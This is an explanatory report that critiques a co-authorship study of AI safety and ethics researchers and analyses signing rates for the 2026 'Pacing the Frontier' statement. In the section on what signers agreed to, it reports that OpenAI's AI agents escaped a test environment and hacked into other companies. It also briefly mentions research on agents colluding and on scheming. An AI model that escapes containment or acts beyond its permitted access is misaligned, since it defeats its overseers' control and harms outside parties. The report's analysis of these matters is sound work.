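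However, only about one in ten respondents in 2023 were women. If the finding comes from the 369 people whose profiles the team looked up, it is based on fewer than 40 women. A comparison in Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey would have included fewer than 50 women, since 91% of the 524 respondents were men.

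## Do safety and ethics researchers work in separate networks?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly co-author with people on their own side, but the divide is less sharp than the best-known figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller, the source of that figure, found that 83.1% of the ties in their co-authorship network stayed within one of the two groups. But by the study's own scoring, about half of the researchers in the network had written on both subjects. Nobody appears to have checked whether other pairs of research areas are more closely connected.

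Like other publication data, the study measures topics and collaboration, not attitudes. Its safety keywords range from "existential risk" to "validation".

### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), five cover language, two specialise in ethics (AIES and FAccT), and one specialises in secure and trustworthy machine learning (SaTML).

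The keyword search described in the first section narrowed the 102,329 papers to 11,831. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then screened these by title and abstract and kept 6,442, with 20,690 authors. The keywords alone were too broad. In a test on 225 papers the team had already sorted, they caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also wrongly flagged 41% of the papers that weren't about safety and 56% of those that weren't about ethics. The language model did much better. When two people checked 120 of its decisions, one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

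Roytburg and Miller used the language model only to decide which papers stayed in the collection. They classified each paper by its score, the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. Papers that scored 1 were "pure safety", those that scored 0 were "pure ethics", and the rest were mixed. They scored each author in the same way, by combining all of that author's papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
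|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (45%) | 2,959 (46%) | 609 (9%) | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 (47%) | 7,264 (35%) | 3,792 (18%) | 20,690 |
| Authors with at least two papers | 1,233 (27%) | 1,003 (22%) | 2,328 (51%) | 4,564 |

The network includes only the authors in the last row, because including authors with only one paper would have made it too sparse to analyse. This removed 78% of the authors and raised the mixed share from 18% to 51%, since anyone with two papers has two chances to cross between safety and ethics.

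If authors picked their topics at random, in the proportions in the first row, 59% of those with exactly two papers would be mixed (1 − 0.446² − 0.459²), and the share would be higher among those with more papers. The actual figure is 51%, so researchers do specialise, but many don't work only on safety or only on ethics.

Some of the crossing may be an artefact of the keywords. "Interpretability" and "testing" are on the safety list, and "transparency" and "deepfakes" are on the ethics list, so a paper on biased hiring software that mentions testing could be scored as mixed. The language model also labelled each included paper as safety or ethics, but Roytburg and Miller don't report how often its label matched the keyword score.

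### What the 83.1% counts

Homophily in this study is the share of ties that join two authors from the same group. Let *S* be the number of ties between two safety authors, *E* the number between two ethics authors, and *X* the number that cross between the groups. Three published figures then follow:

- Safety: *S* / (*S* + *X*) = 73.5%
- Ethics: *E* / (*E* + *X*) = 68.2%
- Overall: (*S* + *E*) / (*S* + *E* + *X*) = 83.1%

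The overall figure is higher than both group figures because it counts the ties between the groups once, against the internal ties of both groups combined, while each group's figure counts all of them against that group's internal ties alone. If 100 ties cross between the groups, the published percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Safety's figure is then 277 out of 377, ethics' figure is 214 out of 314, and the overall figure is 491 out of 591.

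The percentages fit this arithmetic exactly, so the 83.1% must cover ties among authors in just two groups, with no third group for mixed authors. These groups can't consist only of authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", as Roytburg and Miller describe them. Every paper by a pure safety author scores 1 and every paper by a pure ethics author scores 0, so the two could never have written a paper together, and a network of only pure authors would have 100% homophily by definition.

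Roytburg and Miller must therefore have put at least some of the 2,328 mixed authors in the safety and ethics groups, but they don't explain how they sorted them. A cut-off at 0.5 would be the obvious choice, but a different rule could give a different result. Their July 2026 version links to their code and data, so someone else could find out.

### Comparing 83.1% with chance

Some ties would fall within a group even if authors ignored topic altogether. If the two groups had the sizes of the pure groups, 1,233 and 1,003, random mixing would put this share of ties within a group:

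(1,233 / 2,236)² + (1,003 / 2,236)² = 0.505

The *assortativity coefficient* corrects for this. It is 0 when ties are random and 1 when no tie crosses between groups:

*r* = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share) = (0.831 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.66

The true group sizes are unknown because of the mixed authors, but this makes little difference to the coefficient. In *Mixing patterns in networks*, the physicist Newman calculates the expected share from the number of ends of ties each group has, rather than its number of members. By that method, safety has about 55% of the ends, and the coefficient is again 0.66.

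For comparison, Newman reports 0.62 for race among heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992 and 0.59 for American college football teams, which mostly play others in their regional conference. On this scale, safety and ethics authors are strongly separated.

Roytburg and Miller did not publish this coefficient. They tested their results with two null models, which are randomised versions of the network. The first keeps every tie and deals the labels "safety" and "ethics" out again at random. The second keeps each author's number of co-authors but reconnects the ties at random. They ran each model 1,000 times and calculated

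*p* = (random networks with a more extreme result than the real one) / 1,000

For homophily, *p* was far below 0.01 in both cases, so coincidence can't explain the 83.1%.

### Separation that needs no preference

The method has a circularity that neither null model accounts for. The same papers determine both an author's label and the author's ties. When two people write a safety paper together, it creates a tie between them and makes both more likely to be labelled as safety researchers.

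In a hypothetical field where nobody has any preference about whom to work with, every researcher writes two papers, each with a different team. A coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Researchers are grouped by the topic of their papers, and another coin toss assigns those with one of each. Two people who have written a safety paper together each have a 75% chance of ending up in the safety group, so they land in the same group 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), not 50%.

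Real teams often write several papers together, which would increase the effect. Both of Roytburg and Miller's null models break the link between authors' labels and their papers, so neither accounts for this. A better test would keep the teams as they are, shuffle the topics among the papers, then recompute the authors' labels.

A few safety papers with many authors could also raise the homophily of the whole network, because a paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 ties. One paper with 30 authors creates 435 ties, as many as 145 papers with three authors each. *On the relationship between set-based and network-based measures of gender homophily* (2016) describes how to correct for this by giving each tie less weight the more co-authors the paper has. Roytburg and Miller give more weight to pairs with several joint papers, but they mention no correction for the number of authors on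 a paper.

Combining different conferences can create homophily too. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) illustrates this with two small invented fields, one mostly male and one mostly female. Within each field, authors work with the other gender slightly more often than expected by chance. In the combined data, they appear to favour their own gender strongly because people collaborate within their field.

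The same could happen with safety and ethics. Suppose 90% of authors at one conference work on safety and 90% of those at another, equally large conference work on ethics. If people choose co-authors at random within their own conference, 82% of ties will join two people from the same group (0.9² + 0.1²). That is almost the published figure, even though nobody in this example avoids the other group. The real conferences are less clearly divided. AIES and FAccT contributed 1,349 papers, so more than half of the 2,959 pure ethics papers must have appeared elsewhere. Shuffling the labels only within each conference would show how much of the homophily remains after accounting for conference.

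### Would any two specialities look this separate?

People who study similar things tend to write together, so some separation between two research areas is normal. Roytburg and Miller did not run the same analysis on other pairs of areas, such as computer vision and robotics, so we can't tell from their results whether safety and ethics are unusually far apart.

Studies of other fields give only a rough comparison. Zhou and Karaman (2025, *Networks of the Future*) studied 2,860 authors from psychology, computer science and other disciplines who research teams of humans and AI systems. Two authors were 70 times as likely to collaborate if they worked in the same subject area. Roytburg and Miller's figures imply that a tie is about five times as likely within a group as across groups. The two numbers come from different methods, and Zhou and Karaman divided their authors among more subject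 areas, so the comparison doesn't prove that safety and ethics are close. It does suggest that a strong preference for collaborating within one's own subject isn't unusual.

Zhou and Karaman found a still larger effect for employers. Two people at the same institution were 967 times as likely to collaborate. In *Community Structure and Patterns of Scientific Collaboration in Business and Management*, Evans, Lambiotte and Panzarasa (2010) also found strong effects of institution and distance among British management researchers, but only partial support for the idea that people choose collaborators in their own speciality. If safety and ethics researchers tend to work in different departments and cities, that alone would keep many of them from collaborating. Roytburg and Miller did not control for department or city.

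### Distance between the groups

Co-authorship can also connect people indirectly. In the small example in the first section, Ana could reach Fay in three steps. Roytburg and Miller measured the shortest path between pairs of authors, both in steps and in a weighted form in which a tie between people with *w* joint papers has length 1/*w*. Their measure of separation compares average path lengths:

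Δ = safety–ethics average − (safety–safety average + ethics–ethics average) / 2

A positive Δ means that people are farther from the other group than from their own. Roytburg and Miller report that cross-group paths were consistently longer, although the averages looked similar. They also published the share of pairs who can reach each other within a given number of steps:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
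|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Of the cross-group pairs (one safety author and one ethics author), 16.9% are within five steps of each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the group labels were shuffled at random. But an ethics author is more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. The sparse connections among ethics researchers affect the results more than the divide between the groups does. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the within-group average was only one percentage point and could be due to chance.

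### The people in between

*Bridge concentration* is the share of the shortest safety–ethics paths that pass through the best-connected authors:

*B* = (shortest safety–ethics paths through a top author) / (all shortest safety–ethics paths)

Roytburg and Miller summarise their result by writing that 5% of *papers* are responsible for more than 85% of bridging connections, but the detailed figures concern the top 5% of *authors*, or about 228 people:

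| Share of safety–ethics paths | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The 88.1% is weak evidence of a fragile link between the two communities, because the top 5% still carried 86.4% of the paths when the labels were random and so didn't mark real communities. Most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network as a whole, in which a few prolific people connect nearly everyone, including safety researchers with each other.

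Roytburg and Miller's figures run counter to their further claim that the bridges collapse faster than chance would predict when the best-connected authors leave. After the removal of 200 authors, the share of paths through the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired ties.

They have better evidence that well-connected authors hold the two sides together. As they removed more of these authors, homophily rose:

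| Authors removed | Overall | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.1% | 73.5% | 68.2% |
| 100 | 85.8% | 74.4% | 75.9% |
| 200 | 89.7% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| 400 | 90.7% | 83.5% | 82.2% |

Removing the 400 best-connected authors cut the share of ties that cross between the groups from 16.9% to 9.3%, so these authors' ties cross more often than other ties do. One likely reason is that they write more papers, which gives them more chances to work on both subjects. Still, 400 people are almost 9% of the network, and it is hard to imagine an event that would remove all of them and nobody else.

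Papers look less divided between the two fields than researchers do. Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links two papers if they share an author. Its overall homophily was 71.2%, and only 46.5% of the ties involving a safety paper led to another safety paper. This network looks less divided partly because a single bridge author can link many papers. Someone with five safety papers and five ethics papers creates 25 ties between the fields and only 20 within them.

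### The papers the network leaves out

The data stop just as safety research was growing fastest. The proceedings of ICML and NeurIPS for 2025 were not yet available in the archives that Roytburg and Miller used. A count from 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, shows how much this matters. Its authors had a language model classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019:

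| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

Three quarters of the 2,328 safety papers in this count appeared in 2025 and 2026. Many of the newcomers seem to have few links to established safety groups. In 2019, five of the nine papers were connected to a safety organisation or funder that the team tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers it could check were, although the team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations. Because the network mostly ends in 2024, it can't show whether newcomers from other parts of machine learning are bringing in co-authors who work on fairness or forming new groups of their own.

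Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, because they haven't been peer reviewed and because many later appear at conferences and would be counted twice. This probably affects the two sides unequally, since much of the newest safety research first appears as preprints and blog posts. The study also leaves out the law, philosophy and social science journals where ethics researchers publish some of their work.

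### Shared topics, different purposes

Two groups can study the same problems without writing papers together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, sorted by source instead of by keyword. The ethics papers were all those published at AIES and FAccT since 2018, and the safety papers came from an earlier review and the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups.

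They identified seven kinds of risk that both sides study, including AI systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Other topics belonged almost entirely to one side. Ethics researchers wrote about software that manages workers and about people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Safety researchers wrote about outsiders who tamper with an AI agent's reward signals, and about agents that collude with each other or improve themselves.

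Even when ethics and safety researchers studied the same topics, they often did so for different purposes. Ethics researchers tended to want explanations of an AI system's decisions so that people could hold someone accountable when it failed, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent failures. Ethics researchers also often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do.

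Given these differences, a safety researcher and an ethics researcher who both write about "interpretability" may want different things from it and have little to gain from a joint paper. This complicates Roytburg and Miller's suggestion, based on the overlap in the groups' topics, that the barriers between them are more social and institutional than intellectual.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used software to measure how similar the abstracts were in meaning. Similarity increased over the years, mostly because safety papers became more like the typical ethics paper. They warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. Another weakness is that only one of the two authors assigned the categories. They did not study who works with whom, so their results don't show whether safety and ethics researchers are collaborating more.

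### Ties within safety research

*What holds AI safety together*, a smaller study published in 2026, mapped the 1,815 people who wrote 200 influential safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Social science PhD students chose the papers by hand. More than 95% of the researchers were in a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across their papers, but this group made up over 60% of those who scored highest on betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest paths between others. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career.

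Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central to the network, which suggests that the companies' researchers work largely among themselves. Readers objected that 200 papers are too few and that the selection reflects one community's idea of the essential reading. One added that training programmes take mentors from universities and companies, so universities may be credited with work done elsewhere. Famous papers also tend to have many authors, which makes a single connected network more likely.

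### How much safety research there is, and where

Counts of safety research depend heavily on the definition. *How we define AI safety tools*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, explains that ETO wrote its own definition because no accepted one exists. The latest figures in ETO's *AI safety* imply about 56,000 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024. The count of three conferences found 585 safety papers in the same six years.

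| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% |

An article with authors in two countries counts for both, and some articles lack information about where their authors work. China's total would be higher if ETO included articles in Chinese. Among highly cited articles, the United States had a larger lead, with 30% to China's 16%. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an older ETO count, reported that American authors had contributed to 30% of *all* safety articles. The current 21% is not good evidence of a decline, because ETO has since improved its data on authors' affiliations.

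Carnegie Mellon University had the most articles of any institution (646), followed by Tsinghua University (588), the Chinese Academy of Sciences (494), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (452) and Stanford University (445). Among companies, Microsoft had 326 and IBM had 241. The German engineering company Bosch made the top ten with 93, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. In the conference count, by contrast, researchers at Google DeepMind contributed to 107 safety papers, those at OpenAI to 74 and those at Anthropic to 51.

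A broad definition of AI safety includes much ordinary engineering. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* sorted 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, into eight groups by the kind of risk they address. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as wrongly labelled training images. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the smallest group. This breadth is partly due to the search, which matched any form of the words "safe", "robust" and "align". The search ended in November 2023.

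The conference count defined safety more narrowly, with separate classes for general reliability and for fairness, but its safety papers were still mostly about current systems. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 of the 2,328 papers, followed by training models to behave as intended (457) and resistance to malicious inputs (298). Only 34 were about scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine were about controlling systems that may be working against their users.

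## Do signed statements reveal where concern lies?

Signed statements show that some people at a company are concerned, but not how many. In July 2026, Anthropic's employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. Errors in the staff counts are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But signing also depends on whether people hear about a statement, what their employer thinks of it and whether they like the remedy it proposes, so the two workforces could be equally worried.

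### What the signers agreed to

According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised it, according to the technology site Notebookcheck.

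People who signed "Pacing the Frontier" agreed that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down now.

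Signers did not have to give a probability, so "a real risk" could mean 2% to one and 50% to another. The text also doesn't mention extinction. Signers' comments show that people with very different levels of concern could accept the wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought that even an indefinite ban on AI development might become urgent. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes two other OpenAI signers who were much less alarmed. Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one, and the other wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

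Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said they "don't want a pause" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

In thezvi's view, this breadth was deliberate, and a text that called for stopping would have lost many signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, welcomed the statement but thought it was "softpedaling" the danger. Both can be right, since a milder text attracts more people but makes each signature less informative about the signer.

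### How earlier statements drew different signers

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. People outside the industry launched the campaign, and no key figures from the leading companies took part, according to the Chinese news article *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (Huxiu, 2026).

Two months later, the heads of several leading companies did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and proposed no particular measure. The organisers published only the names of signatories who met a certain standard, because they thought this would give the statement more authority. The length of the list is therefore a poor indicator of how many ordinary researchers agreed.

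In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. CBS News reported that the signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the conservative media figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and that the organisers hoped Bannon and Beck would help them reach President Trump's supporters.

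Marta, the researcher from the first section, gives extinction a 10% chance and opposes a government slowdown. She could have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement but neither of the other two. Comparing the lists of signatories would mostly show how people felt about the proposed remedies.

### Signatures by employer

The copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list that akrolsmir made on launch day has 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Only 18 worked elsewhere, including at Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August, and news reports in September still put it at more than 1,300. Most signers apparently signed within days of the launch.

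xAI, which SpaceX has taken over, can have supplied only a few of those 18, and thezvi calls it "conspicuously missing". Its staff may be less worried than others, but there are other possible reasons. More than 50 researchers and engineers had left since the takeover, as Wayt reported in *The SpaceXAI Exodus*, and they may have included some of the likeliest signers. The organisers may also have had few contacts at the company.

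Raw counts favour large employers, so the AI researcher Andrew Trask divided the signatures by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. These are his figures for the evening of 28 July, as thezvi quotes them:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google / DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |

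The 199 signers in the Google row come from all of Google, including its cloud business, but the 10,219 people they are divided by appear to be the staff of Google DeepMind alone. The rate at DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%. Trask gave no rate for Meta.

The other two staff counts are also uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI report their numbers only sporadically, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes, and LinkedIn relies on what people write about themselves. *AI Talent Benefits & Compensation Guide 2026*, a recruitment firm's guide that cites CNBC, gives much lower figures. It estimated that Anthropic had 3,000 to 5,000 employees in May 2026, and reported that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 to 8,000 during the year. Whichever figures are used, a larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI. With the guide's figures, the shares are 11% to 18% at Anthropic and 4%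 to 8% at OpenAI.

### Researchers instead of all employees

All of these rates include recruiters, lawyers and sales staff, whose views say nothing about researchers. A rate for researchers alone would be:

researchers' rate = overall rate × (researchers' share of signers / researchers' share of staff)

Neither share is known, because the companies don't publish reliable counts of research staff and the list of signers doesn't show how many are researchers. Many signers gave no name or no job title, and hundreds are listed as "member of technical staff", a title that both researchers and engineers hold. A few are clearly not researchers, such as an account executive at Anthropic and a lawyer at OpenAI.

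Removing sales staff from the headcount is a partial substitute. In a study of job advertisements, Epoch AI found that sales and related roles had grown to 31% of Anthropic's openings and 28% of OpenAI's. If the same percentages applied to existing staff and none of the sales staff signed, the signing rates would rise to 14.2% at Anthropic and 4.6% at OpenAI, and the ratio between them would barely change.

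The share of researchers who signed could be higher at OpenAI than at Anthropic only if the two companies had very different workforces. If every signer were a researcher and half of Anthropic's staff did research, about 20% of its researchers would have signed. OpenAI would match that if researchers made up only 17% of its staff. A gap that large is possible, since OpenAI is the larger company and sells to more kinds of customer.

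Meta's rank depends much more on the choice of denominator. Its 62 signers make up far less than 1% of a workforce of tens of thousands, most of whom don't develop AI models. If 3,000 employees worked on AI and all the signers were among them, the rate would be 2.1%, slightly above Google's. But the signers include a network engineer, a content producer and someone who works on virtual reality, so the rate among Meta's AI researchers could be well below that. It is therefore unclear whether Google or Meta has the higher rate.

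### Why equally worried companies could sign at different rates

To sign a statement, a person has to agree with it, hear about it in time and decide to add their name. Suppose 40% of the staff at each of two companies agree with a statement. At the first company, half of those who agree hear about it and half of those who hear sign, so 10% of the staff sign. At the second, a quarter of those who agree hear about it and a third of those who hear sign, so about 3% of the staff sign. These are roughly the rates at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the gap between them could arise even if the same share of staff agreed at both.

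Employers can affect the last two steps. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement after its release, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios that his company had helped shape the wording. Corporate approval alone therefore can't explain why the rates at the two companies differ so much. However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement himself, as did several co-founders, and the website lists such people first.

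An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the company's leadership. That makes signing safer for people who are already worried, and it may also attract people who mainly want to show loyalty. Both effects raise the number of signatures, but only the second would make concern look more common than it is. According to the 2025 interviews, company staff also regularly discuss automated AI research, so signing probably set employees apart from their colleagues less than it would have in many university departments.

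Meta's employees had less encouragement to sign. Huxiu reports that on the day of the launch, Mark Zuckerberg published an argument that preaching AI doom and centralising control was more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. People who contradict their chief executive in public probably feel more strongly than people who agree with theirs, so 62 signatories from Meta may, on average, have more conviction than 62 from Anthropic.

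Fear of retaliation could also lower the number of signatures. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Six stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. That letter criticised the signers' own employers, whereas "Pacing the Frontier" asks the government to act, so the jump from 13 signers to more than a thousand doesn't measure how much concern grew.

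The 2026 statement also allowed anonymity, and its use varied by company:

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 (35%) |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 (24%) |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 (18%) |
| Meta | 62 | 11 (18%) |

If people hid their names mainly because their employer disapproved, Meta should have the highest share of anonymous signers, but it has one of the lowest. Google's higher share could reflect caution, since the company had not endorsed the statement, or a habit of privacy. The organisers checked every signer's identity, so signing anonymously still carried some risk, and the most frightened employees may not have signed at all.

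Some workforces may also be more willing to sign petitions of any kind. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more than 160 people at Google signed a letter urging their company and OpenAI to resist the Pentagon's demands over the military use of AI. That is close to the 191 who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day, although the subjects were quite different. It is unknown how many people signed both.

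Finally, an employee might have been worried about AI but rejected the statement's remedy. Some people don't trust the US government with such tools, some expect a slowdown to help China, and others think the statement is too weak. Critics quoted by Huxiu suspected leading companies of trying to change the rules through regulation after losing their lead. An employee who shared that suspicion could refuse to sign despite worrying about AI, while another could sign partly because regulation would protect the company's position.

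### The open-weights letter

Another letter from the same month, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, urged policy makers to widen access to computing power and avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It conceded that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect.

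Organisations, not individuals, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, so there is no count of employees to compare with "Pacing the Frontier". The original version had 25 signers, including Meta and Microsoft. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

| Company | Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" by 28 July | Company's response to "Pacing the Frontier" | Company signed the open-weights letter |
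|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Endorsed it | No |
| OpenAI | 330 | Endorsed it | Yes |
| Google | 191 | No immediate reply to CNN | Yes |
| Meta | 62 | Declined to comment | Yes |

The responses from Google and Meta come from a CNN report in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

Just over half of the launch-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier" worked for companies that signed the open-weights letter. Nobody asked those employees about open weights, so their employers' signatures don't show that they support them. A researcher could consistently hold both positions, wanting governments to be able to slow the most advanced development and everyone to have access to less capable models.

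Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes that summer's statements as competing theories of danger. Some of their backers feared that a few companies would control AI, and others feared that powerful abilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Both groups were worried about AI, so favouring open weights doesn't show that a researcher is unconcerned.

Company signatures are an even weaker guide to what researchers think, because commercial interests are involved. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models and did not sign, but OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models and did, so the business model doesn't fully explain who signed. Amodei set out Anthropic's position three days after the letter, warning of cyberattacks and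 biological attacks but writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, as Willison recounts.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry's race to superintelligence. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but felt they had to reach superintelligence first.

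Two Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". A few days after the resignation, Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others, warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

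These statements are more informative about each person than a signature. Hubinger gave a probability, an outcome and a deadline. Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the median of 10% that machine learning researchers gave in 2022 when asked about losing control of AI. But that question had no deadline and also covered outcomes short of extinction, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic even though the numbers match.

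The warnings are much less useful for judging how common such views are. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, and safety researchers are already known to be unusually worried. People who are not worried rarely resign in public to say so, and reporters would have little reason to cover them if they did. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had also signed "Pacing the Frontier" by 28 July, so adding their warnings to the signatures as evidence of widespread concern would count the same three people twice.

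Coxon had worked at both companies, and the contrast he draws between them fits their signing rates. But it is one person's impression, and he left OpenAI before that summer's events, which may have changed views there.

Marks's remark about seniority is a claim about his colleagues. It differs from the 2023 survey, which found that seniority had little effect across the field. Both could be true if frontier companies are unusual. Senior people are prominent among the signers of "Pacing the Frontier", but thezvi thinks the organisers focused on them. If so, they would be overrepresented even if junior staff were just as worried.

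## Why do colleagues' views resemble each other?

Participants in the 2025 interviews about automated AI research generally said that their colleagues' views were similar to their own. Field et al. did not interview those colleagues, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, so the resemblance may be weaker than participants reported. Where it is real, it has four possible explanations.

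People may join a group because they already share its views (selection). Colleagues may change each other's minds (social influence). They may see the same evidence or work in the same conditions, and reach the same conclusion independently. Or they may share an incentive, such as company stock or a research grant, that rewards one opinion over another. Interviewees mentioned versions of all four explanations for the divide between companies and universities, and all could operate at once.

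### What each explanation predicts for someone who changes jobs

Suppose Marta, the vision researcher from the first section, leaves her university for a frontier company. Every six months, she answers a survey question about how likely AI is to take over AI research within five years.

| Explanation | Before the move | After the move | If she later returns to a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | She already thinks like her future colleagues | Her view stays the same | Her view stays the same |
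| Social influence | She thinks like her university colleagues | She drifts towards the people she works with most | She drifts back |
| Shared evidence or conditions | She thinks like her university colleagues | She changes her mind after seeing results that outsiders can't see | She keeps her view until newer evidence replaces it |
| Shared incentives | She says what suits a university career | She says what suits the company | Her statements change again once she has sold her stock |

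Influence and evidence are hard to tell apart because colleagues pass on both opinions and facts. One way to separate them would be to compare two recruits who have the same access to unreleased models but join teams with different opinions. The recruits should end up agreeing with each other if evidence matters most, and with their own teams if influence does. Discussion doesn't always produce agreement, though. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that even people at the companies who don't believe in AGI have these conversations at work.

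An employee who owns stock in an AI company gains if investors expect rapid progress, but may lose if governments expect a disaster and restrict the company. The employee could therefore become more confident in public about what AI will do and less open about its dangers, without any change in private opinion.

### Two histories behind the same survey result

Most evidence on researchers' attitudes comes from asking each person only once. If a survey found that 60 of 100 company researchers and 30 of 100 university researchers were worried about automated AI research, the difference could have arisen in at least two ways.

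In the first history, all 200 people started at universities, and 90 of them were worried. Sixty of the worried people and 40 of the others left for jobs at a company, and nobody changed their mind. In the second history, the 100 people who left were a random half, so 45 of them were worried. Another 15 became worried at the company. Among those who stayed at universities, 15 of the 45 worried people stopped worrying.

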